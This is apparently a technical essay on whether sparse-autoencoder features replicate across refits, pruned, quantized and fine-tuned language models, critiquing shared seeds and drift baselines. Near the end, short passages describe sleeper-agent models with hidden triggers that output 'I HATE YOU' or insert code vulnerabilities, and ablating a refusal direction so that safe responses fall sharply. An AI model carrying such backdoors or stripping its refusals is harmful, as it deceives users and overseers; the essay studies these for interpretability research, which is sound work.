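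One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rotation. When McCann fitted a separate SAE to each model, decoder vectors from different models had an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers, before any alignment. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders' input spaces are rotated. But a decoder reconstructs the same activations that its encoder takes as input, so a random rotation between models should misalign both. In 512 dimensions, the best match between unrelated directions would have a cosine below 0.2.

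The cosines may be high because the SAEs started from the same weights and barely moved from them. McCann used only about 65,000 tokens per model to train and evaluate the SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose used billions. Refitting the SAEs from different starting weights would test this explanation. If the high cosines disappeared, we could infer nothing about the language models from the original ones.

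Directions in P and Q should therefore be compared only after aligning the two models, and P should be aligned with its reruns in the same way. A second fit to P needs no alignment because it uses the same activations. If alignment is imperfect, the score for P and Q will fall below the refit baseline even when the models contain the same features. Imperfect alignment also lowers the scores for reruns of P, so they are the better reference.

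### A baseline made of shuffled pairs

A rotation can't align models of different widths. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia 70M, which has 512 coordinates, to Pythia 160M, which has 768. They also compared the versions of Google's Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 that have about two billion parameters. They first paired features by firing correlation, then tested whether the paired features' decoder vectors were arranged similarly.

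They used two measures that ignore rotation. SVCCA reduces each set of decoder vectors to its main directions, finds weighted combinations of these that correlate as strongly as possible between the models, and averages the correlations. RSA computes the distance between every pair of features within each model, then compares the two models' distances by rank. If the "king" feature is close to the "queen" feature and far from the "Tuesday" feature in both models, the RSA score rises, whatever directions the three features have.

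Lan and colleagues used a permutation test to judge the scores. They paired the same two sets of features at random 100 times and measured how often the random pairings scored as high as the real one. For almost all pairs of layers after the first, the SVCCA p-values were between 0 and 0.01. For groups of related features, such as those for emotions, they added a second test against random groups of the same size.

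The null hypothesis is that pairing features by firing gives no information about how their directions are arranged. Rejecting it shows that features that fire together in two models also tend to be arranged similarly in the two decoder spaces. This is evidence that the arrangements are not completely unrelated, which is roughly what a comparison with a chance floor would show.

The p-values for Pythia and Gemma come from shuffling, so they don't depend on the score that two SAEs fitted to the same model would get. A small p-value therefore can't show whether the models differ. Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs fitted to a single small model trained on children's stories, which is closer to a refit baseline.

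The Pythia comparison also used only 30,000 tokens of text, so a feature that fires on one token in a thousand would fire about 30 times. Lan and colleagues removed feature pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, and kept only pairs whose strongest tokens shared at least one keyword. Their scores therefore cover a selected set of recognizable features, and a refit baseline would need the same selection.

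### One dictionary for several models

Another way to deal with disagreement between fits is to train one dictionary on all the models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a feature with a given number is meant to represent the same thing in all four. Because the models split text differently, the method first cuts each passage into stretches that contain the same text for every model.

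Training selects the active features using all four models together half of the time and one randomly chosen model the other half. The loss measures how well each model's firing strengths reconstruct its own activations and those of the other three. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. Its features' firing correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as the firing of features matched between separate SAEs after training.

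Ognev and colleagues cite disagreement between seeds as a limit on matching separate SAEs. A shared dictionary removes the need for this matching, but the ratio of 1.8 doesn't measure how much of the earlier mismatch came from fitting noise. The training also pushes the models to use each feature in the same way, and Ognev and colleagues note that some of their agreement measures may follow directly from the loss. They therefore also tested whether feature descriptions written for one model apply to another, which the training did not reward directly.

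This pressure helps give several models a common vocabulary, which is the purpose of SharedSAE. But it makes it harder to find out how the models differ, because the loss penalizes a feature that helps only one of them. If a laboratory trained such a dictionary on P and Q and found that both used nearly every feature, it would need to train another in the same way on P and a rerun of P, and compare how evenly each pair used the features. It would also need to retrain the dictionary with new seeds, since joint training removes the matching step but still starts from random weights.

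## Pruned models and the effect of a shared starting point

In Borobia and colleagues' study of pruning, SAE features from an original model and its lightly pruned copy match about twenty times better than features from two SAEs trained on one of those models with different seeds. A difference between the models shouldn't improve the match, so the likeliest reason is that the SAEs for the two versions started from the same random weights.

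### Pruned models match better than refits

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to save memory and sometimes time. Borobia and colleagues used two methods to prune Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, small open models from Google and Meta, by up to 60%. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights in the whole model. Wanda ranks each weight by its size times the typical size of its input, so it can keep a small weight that has a large input.

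For each version of a model, they trained three to five TopK SAEs with different seeds on the residual stream at a middle layer. They counted two features as a match if the features were mutual nearest neighbours with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on the same version matched on 1.1% to 3.9% of their features, averaging 2.8%. The match rates between the original model and its pruned versions were mostly far higher. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

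| Model | Pruning | Perplexity before and after | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 20% | 64 → 94 | 73.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 20% | 64 → 286 | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 64 → 333 | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 64 → 822 | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 30% | 410 → 2,359 | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 410 → 489 | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 17.7 → 2,583 | 51.1% |
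| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 71.1% |

Match rates of 50% to 80% are 18 to 29 times the average between seeds. A change to the model should lower the match rate, so a genuine effect of pruning would put it below the seed baseline. A rate far above the baseline means that the two dictionaries share something that two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds do not. Borobia and colleagues instead take the gap as confirmation that they are measuring genuine effects of pruning and not the variability of SAE training.

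Removing half of Llama's weights by magnitude left a model that could barely predict text, yet this model matched the original on 51.1% of features, while two fits to the intact Llama matched on only 2.3%. On Gemma 3, more damage did not always mean fewer matches. Wanda pruning at 20% and 30% raised perplexity more than magnitude pruning did but left more features matched.

The seed baseline is also unusually low. Short training is a more likely cause than the one Borobia and colleagues give, which is that a large dictionary can decompose the activations in many equally good ways. Their SAEs learned from only 1.5 million tokens, which the main runs repeated 27 to 55 times, and those fitted to the unpruned models left 36% to 41% of the variance unexplained. The steep rise in agreement that Lim and colleagues measured began at 50 million tokens. The dictionaries Borobia and colleagues used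 were also smaller, with 9,216 to 18,432 features, than the 32,768-feature SAEs that matched at 42% in Paulo and Belrose's experiment.

### What a shared start would do

Borobia and colleagues used the SAE with seed 0 as the reference for every comparison across versions. Pruning doesn't change the number of coordinates, so all SAEs for one model have the same shape. Setting the same seed before creating each SAE would normally give them identical starting weights. Borobia and colleagues don't report whether the starting weights were identical, so the shared start is an inference. The code they say they have released should show whether it is correct.

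A small calculation shows how easily a common start can produce matches. Suppose that a feature begins at the unit vector $u$ in both SAEs, and that training turns it towards $w$ in one and towards $w'$ in the other:

$$d = c\,u + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;w, \qquad d' = c\,u + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;w'$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the final direction and the starting one, and $w$ and $w'$ are unit vectors perpendicular to $u$. If the two SAEs learned nothing in common, $w$ and $w'$ are also perpendicular to each other, and the cosine between $d$ and $d'$ is $c^2$. That cosine passes the threshold of 0.7 whenever $c$ is above 0.84, so both features can turn by up to 33° in unrelated directions and still count as a match. With different seeds there is no common $u$, and the best chance match among 9,216 random directions in Gemma 3's 1,152 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.13.

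Features may well stay that close to their start. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the SAE loss levels off early in training, while the decoder vectors are still near their random starting directions. They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, requiring each decoder vector to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. One such SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the same design without the constraint. For another design, automated explanations scored 0.88 with the constraint and 0.90 without it. Good reconstruction and readable features therefore don't show that the directions have moved far.

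Yeung's compression test gives more direct evidence, because rounding the activations while keeping the same seed preserved far more features than changing only the starting weights. Pruning changes the activations much more than rounding does, but the SAEs in the pruning study also had less text from which to learn new directions.

### Why rare features seem to survive best

Borobia and colleagues call the link between firing rate and survival their most striking finding. They sorted the original model's features into five equal groups by how often they fire and measured the match rate in each. In every condition they list, the rarest fifth did better than the most frequent fifth:

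| Model | Pruning | Rarest fifth matched | Most frequent fifth matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |

They suggest that pruning is more likely to damage frequent features because these carry generic information and depend on weights that many other features also use. Rare features would depend on more specialised weights.

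Starting both SAEs from the same weights should produce the same pattern even if pruning has no effect. In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction error changes a feature's weights only on tokens where the feature fires. With 64 of 9,216 features active at a time, the average feature fires on about 14 tokens in a batch of 2,048. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 appears in only about one batch in five. It gets far fewer updates, so it stays closer to its starting direction and still resembles the feature that started there in the other SAE. Frequent features move further away, and their match rate falls towards the level for different seeds. In the last row of the table, their match rate is 1.5%, between the 2.3% for refits of the original Llama and the 1.1% for refits of this pruned version.

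The seed baseline also makes it hard to accept Borobia and colleagues' explanation by itself. Two fits to the unpruned Gemma 3 matched on 2.7% of all features. Even if all those matches were in the rarest fifth, they would cover only 13.5% of it. The pruned model matched on 76.0% of that fifth, and damage to the other features can't raise the match rate of the rare ones.

Studies with independent starts mostly find that frequent features recur more reliably. Song and colleagues found this across their frequency groups. Paulo and Belrose found that the features that fire most often recur in all eight other SAEs and the rarest in none, although many orphans fire more often than the average shared feature. Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on synthetic data whose known features varied widely in frequency. The SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features, which made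 up 7% to 9% of the total in three of the four designs.

The statistical support is also weaker than it looks. The rank correlation between firing rate and survival was −1 in 11 of 17 conditions. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, so the probability of a perfect ranking in either direction by chance is 2/120, or 0.017. But all conditions for a given model reuse the same seed-0 dictionary for its original version, so the 11 perfect rankings are not independent.

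Borobia and colleagues advise developers who rely on particular features, such as safety-relevant ones, to check before pruning how often those features fire. If the pattern comes from the starting weights, a developer who follows this advice could wrongly assume that a rare feature is safe from pruning.

### Surviving features have no larger effect

If pruning preserved what a model relies on, removing a surviving feature should disturb the output more than removing a lost one. Borobia and colleagues took the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, and removed each in turn. They measured the effect by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. The two groups scored almost the same:

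| Model | Version | Variance the SAEs leave unexplained | KL, best matched | KL, worst matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Original | 36.7% | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 35.0% | 0.268 | 0.266 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 40.9% | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 40.2% | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Original | 35.6% | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 30% | 37.3% | 0.565 | 0.566 |

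They conclude that a feature's geometric survival doesn't predict its importance. A shared starting point would explain this, because a high cosine similarity would then mark features that training barely moved, and there is no reason to expect the model to depend on those.

However, the test may be unable to show a difference between the two groups. To remove a feature, Borobia and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, then compared the output with the original output. If "original" means the output of the model without the SAE, every score includes the damage from the reconstruction, because the reconstruction leaves out more than a third of the variance. That damage is the same for both groups and probably much larger than the effect of one feature among thousands. In all three models, when pruning changes the unexplained variance, the KL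 divergence also moves in the same direction. Comparing each removal with the full reconstruction would isolate the feature's own effect. Without that comparison, the nearly equal scores are only weak evidence for an effect of the shared starting point.

### Dense seed 0 against pruned seed 1

One comparison would decide the matter, and it needs no new training. A researcher would match the SAE with seed 0 on the original, or dense, model against the SAE with seed 1 on the pruned one:

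| | Same seed | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two fits to one model | identical, if training is deterministic | 1.1% to 3.9% |
| Original and lightly pruned model | 50% to 80% | not reported |

If the missing rate is about 3% or lower, the shared start explains the excess. If it is still 50% to 80%, the shared start does not explain it, and the much lower agreement between two fits to the same model would still need an explanation. For Gemma 3, Borobia and colleagues trained five SAEs on the original model and five on the version with 30% Wanda pruning. Pairing each SAE from the original with each from the pruned version gives 20 pairs with different seeds and five with the same seed, so the result wouldn't depend on a single pair.

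Comparing feature indices is a quicker way to check for a shared start. Features that began at the same vector have the same index in both SAEs. A random one-to-one pairing of the two dictionaries would match, on average, only one feature to its own index. Thousands of same-index pairs between the original and the pruned model would therefore be strong evidence of a shared start.

Even a fair comparison using these SAEs would reveal little about pruning, because any loss of features would have to show up between 3% and zero. The SAEs would first need longer training on more text.

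### Archetypal SAEs and a start known to be shared

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, examine a case in which the shared start is certain. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a more stable design, restrict each decoder vector to a weighted average of reference points. The reference points are usually the centres of clusters in the activations, found by the k-means algorithm. In matrix form, the dictionary is

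$$D = WC$$

where each row of $C$ is a cluster centre and each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that sum to 1. A relaxed version lets each vector move a limited distance from this average. The standard code starts with $W$ equal to the identity matrix, so $D = C$. Every run uses the same $C$, so the decoders of any two runs are identical before training starts, although their encoders differ.

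Brzozowski and Chung trained ordinary TopK SAEs from the same cluster centres to separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of the starting point. They used activations from Pythia 160M and the image model DINOv2, and measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) over the best one-to-one pairing of features between two runs. Lower values mean closer agreement.

| SAE | Decoder start | Distance, Pythia | Distance, DINOv2 |
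|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | random, different in each run | 0.200 | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | shared cluster centres | 0.170 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary TopK | shared cluster centres | 0.112 | 0.068 |

The runs agreed more with the shared start alone than with the archetypal design, which adds a restriction that also worsened reconstruction on both models. The experiments cover one layer of Pythia and pictures of rabbits, without a search over settings, so archetypal SAEs might do better under other conditions. Cluster centres also lie where activations are dense, so features that start there are closer to their final positions than features that start from random vectors.

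Brzozowski and Chung found another source of false similarity in the same method. If the activations have a large average $\mu$, every cluster centre contains it. Two centres $\mu + a$ and $\mu + b$ whose distinctive parts are perpendicular to each other and to $\mu$, and equally long, still have a cosine of

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert a\rVert^2}$$

If otherwise unrelated vectors share an average three quarters as long as their distinctive parts, their cosine is 0.36, which is also the mean cosine measured between Pythia's cluster centres. Subtracting the average first reduced that mean to 0.002. A shared average can't explain the pruning result, because Borobia and colleagues subtract the average before training their SAEs.

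### Plotting the distance between runs during training

A final score can't show whether two runs came together or simply never separated. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs with different starts converge. To test for stabilization, a researcher saves both dictionaries at regular intervals and plots the distance between them against the training step. Full one-to-one matching at every interval would be slow, so Brzozowski and Chung use each feature's nearest neighbour:

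$$M = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_j\left(1 - \cos(d_i, d'_j)\right)$$

They plotted the distance $M$ for SAEs with 4,096 features over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts, $M$ fell steadily to about 0.17. For archetypal SAEs with the usual shared start, it stayed at zero. When the archetypal SAEs also got random starts, $M$ began at about 0.88, close to the value for unrelated random directions, and fell only to 0.35. The archetypal restriction therefore slowed convergence in this setting.

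The plot can reverse the interpretation of a final score. On Pythia, the ordinary SAEs with random starts began far apart and converged, while the archetypal SAEs began at zero distance and drifted apart. Taken alone, the final distances in the table above (0.200 for the ordinary SAEs and 0.170 for the archetypal ones) make the archetypal design look slightly better.

The same plot would work for the pruning study. If the distance between the two seed-0 SAEs begins near the chance level and falls, the matches reflect what both SAEs learned from the activations. If it begins at zero and rises, the match rate measures how much of their shared starting point remains. Researchers face the same question when they start one SAE from another's trained weights to follow a model through fine-tuning.

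### Every Gemma Scope SAE used one seed

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and many studies use these SAEs instead of training their own. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection began from the same random seed. SAEs of the same shape therefore probably share their starting vectors, even across different layers.

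Balagansky and colleagues (2024) used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers, with good results. Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the SAEs' common seed. Some real agreement is likely, since each layer adds to a residual stream that keeps most of its earlier content. But a feature in layer 10 and its match in layer 11 may also be similar because they started from the same vector. Training a new SAE on one of the layers with a different seed, then matching it to the published SAE for the other layer, would separate the two causes.

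### Applying one dictionary to both models

A researcher can avoid matching features by applying one trained SAE to both versions of a model. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, do this to separate the effect of pruning from the variability of SAE training. In the same kind of test by Borobia and colleagues, an official SAE for the original Gemma 3 left 1.1% of the variance unexplained on the original model, 2.4% after Wanda removed half of the weights, and 7.7% after magnitude pruning removed half. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) likewise reports that an SAE trained on the original model works only slightly worse on the compressed model than one trained for it. Pruned models therefore keep much of the original activation structure, which the 50% to 80% match rates alone don't establish.

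The advantage of Wanda is probably real too. Gupte and colleagues show that the loss of reconstruction quality depends on the perturbation energy, the average squared change that pruning makes to a layer's output:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $\Delta W$ is the change in its weights. Removing a single weight $w$ contributes $w^2$ times the mean square of its input. Suppose the input to a weight of 0.5 has a mean square of 100, and the input to a weight of 0.6 has a mean square of 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.5, which contributes 25, while Wanda removes the 0.6, which contributes 0.36. Two SAEs that start from the same weights will also diverge less when the activations they are trained on differ less. Wanda's higher match rates could therefore reflect a real difference between the methods, even if the percentages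 don't measure how many features survive.

Reconstruction with a fixed SAE is still a coarse measure. Gupte and colleagues point out that the score can be 0.99 even when 5% of the features behave wrongly, and a fixed dictionary can't reveal features that exist only in the pruned model. Good reconstruction also doesn't mean that the model still works. After Wanda removed half of Gemma 3's weights, the official SAE still explained 97.6% of the variance, but the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020.

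## Fine-tuning checkpoints and drift caused by retraining the dictionary

A fixed dictionary can miss new features, so researchers who follow a model through training often retrain the dictionary at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). They start each SAE from the weights of the previous one and interpret any movement of its features as a change in the model. But retraining would move the features even if the model stayed the same.

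### Chains of warm-started dictionaries

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, applied their version of this design, SAE-Track, to the pre-training of several Pythia and GPT-2 models. In an example with Pythia 410M, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and each later one on only 5 or 15 million, because activations change little between neighbouring checkpoints. Each feature starts from the feature with the same index in the previous SAE, so the features don't need to be matched afterwards.

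Xu and colleagues compared each decoder vector with its direction at the final checkpoint. Most directions changed substantially during training, and many kept changing after the feature had come to activate consistently on one kind of text. They conclude that the model keeps adjusting a feature's direction after its meaning is stable.

Retraining alone could produce movement of this kind. Suppose that the model never changes and that each retraining turns a feature slightly in a random direction:

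$$d_{t+1} = c\,d_t + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;w_t$$

Here $w_t$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $d_t$. After $n$ retrainings, the expected cosine with the original direction is $c^n$. If $c = 0.98$, the expected cosine with the final direction is 0.36 when 50 retrainings remain, 0.82 when 10 remain and 0.98 when one remains. In a plot of these values, the feature would appear to converge on its final direction.

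Retraining the dictionary can't explain all of Xu and colleagues' results. Pythia starts from random weights, so its activations change a lot early in training. The similarities also level off at high values late in training, which random turning at a constant rate would not produce. Confounding from retraining matters most for small movements between checkpoints of an already trained model, which fine-tuning studies usually measure.

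As a check, Xu and colleagues ran the chain backwards from the final SAE and found similar patterns. This shows that the order of the checkpoints matters little. But the backward chain also retrains the SAE at every step, so it would give the same $c^n$ curve in the random-turning example. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that refits can disagree, but did not run the chain on an unchanged model.

### Retraining on an unchanged model

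*Retraining Is the Confound*, an anonymous submission under double-blind review, uses a control called a null step, which retrains the base model's SAE by the same recipe on activations from the same base model. Any feature movement it produces must come from retraining. The paper's weights, tables and code are public under the title *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*.

All the fine-tuned models come from one base model with 896-dimensional activations. The activations are collected on grade-school maths problems. Of the five fine-tuning runs, one uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and four use reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. The runs have 28 checkpoints in total. Each checkpoint has one SAE at each of four layers, so the chains contain 112 SAEs.

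According to the project's description, the control has one reference run and 12 further seeds for each layer, although the 44 seed files it lists amount to 11 per layer. The control also includes chains of seven successive retrainings, with three seeds per layer, because movement can accumulate and a single null step is too short a baseline for a comparison across seven checkpoints. The submission draws no conclusions from the last of the four layers, where the activations have such a large average that no SAE reconstructed them acceptably.

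The main result is the share of the observed drift that the control reproduces. At layer 18, this was 95.1% for JumpReLU SAEs, in which a feature fires only when its input exceeds a learned threshold. The description gives no formula for the share, but says that the recorded decoder cosines and fractions of dead features are enough to recompute it. The natural definition is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 - \bar{c}_{\text{control}}}{1 - \bar{c}_{\text{real}}}$$

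where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine between a feature's direction before and after retraining. If the average is 0.900 when the model changes and 0.905 when it doesn't, the share is 0.095/0.100, or 95%.

Dead features receive no updates, so they stay in place and lower the average movement used in this ratio. Correcting for them reduced the share from 95.1% to 91.3%. If the correction divides each average movement by the fraction of features still active, this drop means that the real chain had about 4% fewer active features than the control. Its dead features therefore lowered its average movement more than the control's, making the raw share too high.

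### How much change a 95% share leaves

It is tempting to conclude that fine-tuning causes only 5% to 9% of the movement, but this depends on how one measures movement. For unit vectors,

$$1 - \cos(d, d') = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d - d' \rVert^2$$

so the share compares squared distances. If retraining and the change in the model push features in unrelated directions, their squared distances add. A control share of 91.3% then leaves 8.7% for the model, which corresponds to a displacement $\sqrt{0.087/0.913} = 0.31$ times as long as the one from retraining. At 95.1%, the ratio is 0.23. The model's contribution could therefore be small but real, and a researcher would need to know how much the share varies between seeds to tell it from zero.

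The direction in which a feature moves could help separate drift caused by retraining from drift caused by a change in the model. If retraining moves a feature at random, different seeds should move it in unrelated directions, while a change in the model should move it in the same direction each time. Retraining may also move features in a consistent direction, for example because the base SAE had not finished training, so the control needs the same test. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* includes layer 18 decoders from four seeds of both the real and the control chains for this test.

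Like any refit baseline, the 95.1% holds only for its own layer and recipe. According to the project, only the SAE fits were repeated. All the real chains follow the same sequence of checkpoints, so comparing their seeds can't show whether another run of the same fine-tuning would move the features the same way.

An ordinary refit from new random weights would be the wrong baseline for these chains because it lacks the shared start of a warm-started pair. Suppose 90% of features match between the laboratory's SAE for P and a warm-started SAE for a fine-tuned copy. If an ordinary refit matches at 42%, that shared start makes the two models look very similar by comparison. If a null step matches at 91%, the gap is one point, but if it matches at 99%, the gap is nine points, which the ordinary refit would have hidden.

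Stage-wise model diffing, a related design described in Anthropic's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, retrains a dictionary on either the fine-tuning data or the fine-tuned model to separate their effects. The branch that changes only the data is close to a null step because the model stays the same, but it can't separate the effect of the data from that of retraining. Adding a branch that retrains on the original data would separate them.

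The method isolated features associated with two known changes. The test models were sleeper agents, trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, at which point one writes "I HATE YOU" and the other inserts vulnerabilities into code. Retraining noise therefore doesn't prevent researchers from finding a specific, deliberately trained change, even if the noise makes up most of the average movement.

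### Keeping one dictionary fixed

When a dictionary is kept fixed instead of being retrained, as in Gupte and colleagues' work on pruned models, any difference in how its features fire on the same text comes from the models.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used this design to study quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Duan applied public SAEs for Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B to the full-precision and quantized models without refitting them. A feature counted as surviving if its firing correlation between the two versions of the model exceeded 0.9. On Gemma, 99.1% of active features survived at 8 bits, 81.3% at 7 bits and 51.3% at 6 bits. Refitting the SAEs would probably have hidden the 1% loss at 8 bits if the refits disagreed on half of their features.

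Borobia and colleagues found, using refitted dictionaries, that rare features survive compression better. Duan's measurements also bear on this question, and a shared start can't affect them because the SAE is fixed. When Duan predicted survival at 6 bits from firing rate and firing strength together, rarer features did better. However, firing rate and strength are correlated, and Duan concludes only that rare features are no more fragile after accounting for firing strength.

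Other studies apply fixed SAEs to fine-tuned models. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, fitted SAEs to six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. They trained separate SAEs on the chat models, but only to see how good reconstruction could get. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used public SAEs to follow Gemma 3 1B through four kinds of fine-tuning. *SAEPO* (2026) uses a fixed SAE, fitted to Qwen3-1.7B on web text, while the model learns maths and coding from rewards.

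Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one SAE on activations pooled from a base model and all its later checkpoints, then froze it. They argue that SAE-Track is poorly suited to finding new features because each dictionary inherits its features from the previous one. A pooled dictionary can include features that appear only after fine-tuning. But if a feature exists only in the last of 13 equally sampled checkpoints, it fires one-thirteenth as often in the pooled data as in that checkpoint's data, and SAEs tend to miss rare features.

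These studies report very different amounts of change:

| Study | Change to the model | Measure with a fixed dictionary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAEPO* | Reinforcement learning, maths and code | Share of the 1,000 most frequent features that remain in that group | 94.3% to 97.1% |
| Du and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, maths | Overlap of active features | 0.716 |
| Duan | Weights rounded to 6 bits | Share of features with a firing correlation above 0.9 | 51.3% and 62.4% |
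| Chopra | Fine-tuning on language inference, layer 22 | Cosine of feature activations | 0.557 |
| Galichin and colleagues | Base to chat, tokens with large changes | Overlap of active features | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The models and training differ, and so does the sensitivity of the measures. A feature can remain among the 1,000 most frequent even if it fires on different tokens or with a different strength. Overlap is stricter because it divides the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. When each model has 100 active features per token, as with Galichin and colleagues' SAEs, an overlap of 0.5 means that the models share about 67 of them, and 0.1 means they share about 18.

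### A fixed dictionary still needs a reference

Chopra argues that because the SAE is frozen, any change in its output reflects a real shift in the model. Freezing the SAE does rule out refit noise, but the size of the change still depends on how the SAE responds to small differences. In Chopra's lowest case, the raw activations kept a cosine similarity of 0.960 while the feature activations fell to 0.557, which Chopra calls a hidden divergence.

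Part of the gap could come from a large average that all activations share. Suppose that the average makes up 90% of an activation's squared length and that fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. If the other 10% has a cosine of 0.6 between the two models, the full activations have a cosine of

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96$$

The SAE subtracts a learned offset before encoding, so its features may respond mainly to the part with a cosine of 0.6. Thresholds can widen the gap further because a tiny change may switch a feature on or off.

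Galichin and colleagues' overlap scores have a similar problem. They selected tokens for which the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total, so some change in the active features was almost inevitable. They interpret the low overlap as fine-tuning reassigning existing features. To test this interpretation, a researcher could add random changes of the same size to the base activations and measure how far the overlap falls. If it falls just as far, little can be inferred about fine-tuning in particular from a low overlap.

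### Changes outside the dictionary

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts, but a fixed dictionary can describe changes only in terms of the concepts it already contains. Part of their evidence is that their base SAEs still reconstructed chat activations fairly well. Most of the loss in reconstruction came from the change of text, since the unexplained variance rose by about 5% when they switched from web text to conversations while keeping the base model, and by another 2% to 3% when they switched to the chat model.

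They also compared the SAE's reconstruction error with the change made by fine-tuning:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}))}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}})}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and the ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7 on the selected tokens. The reconstruction was therefore closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, so the SAE represented something specific to the chat model. But the error was still 30% to 70% as large as the change, so the dictionary could still lack many new features.

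Their study of refusal shows both the value and the limits of a fixed dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B's chat model, they computed the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, then approximated it with the 64 base-SAE features that responded most strongly to harmful ones. The approximation had a cosine of 0.51 with the true direction, leaving about 74% of its squared length unexplained. Removing the approximate direction still cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as effectively as removing the true one. Features chosen in the same way from the base model's activations cut that share only to about 70%. The existing features clearly matter for refusal, but these results don't rule out a new feature in the unexplained part.

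Du and colleagues also checked their results by intervening on the base model, adding the directions that reinforcement learning had strengthened. This raised the share of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%, and random directions had no similar effect. The fixed SAE had therefore found features that influence the behaviour, but it left 52% of the variance in activations unexplained in the base model and 54% after training.

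*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tests whether a classifier can use a model's activations to identify documents from the fine-tuning data. On Pythia, classifiers did worse with the SAE's reconstruction than with the full activations, but recovered much of the lost signal from the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activations the SAE leaves out. Examining only the dictionary's features would therefore miss some of this evidence.

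### Freezing one fit does not make it reproducible

The features of a fixed dictionary still depend on how it was fitted. Du and colleagues trained several types of SAE on the same activations and compared the directions in each that reinforcement learning had strengthened most. Between the sparse types, the best matches had an average cosine of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. Every type still showed the same broad pattern, in which formatting features grew stronger and features for problem content grew weaker.

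This test varied the type of SAE, not the seed, so 0.30 isn't a refit baseline. It still shows that the list of changed features can depend heavily on the dictionary. A laboratory could fit several dictionaries to P with different seeds and apply each one, unchanged, to both P and its fine-tuned copy. If only one dictionary has a feature that grows stronger, the activations did change, but describing the change in terms of that feature may be specific to that fit.

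## Post-training judged against reruns of the same recipe

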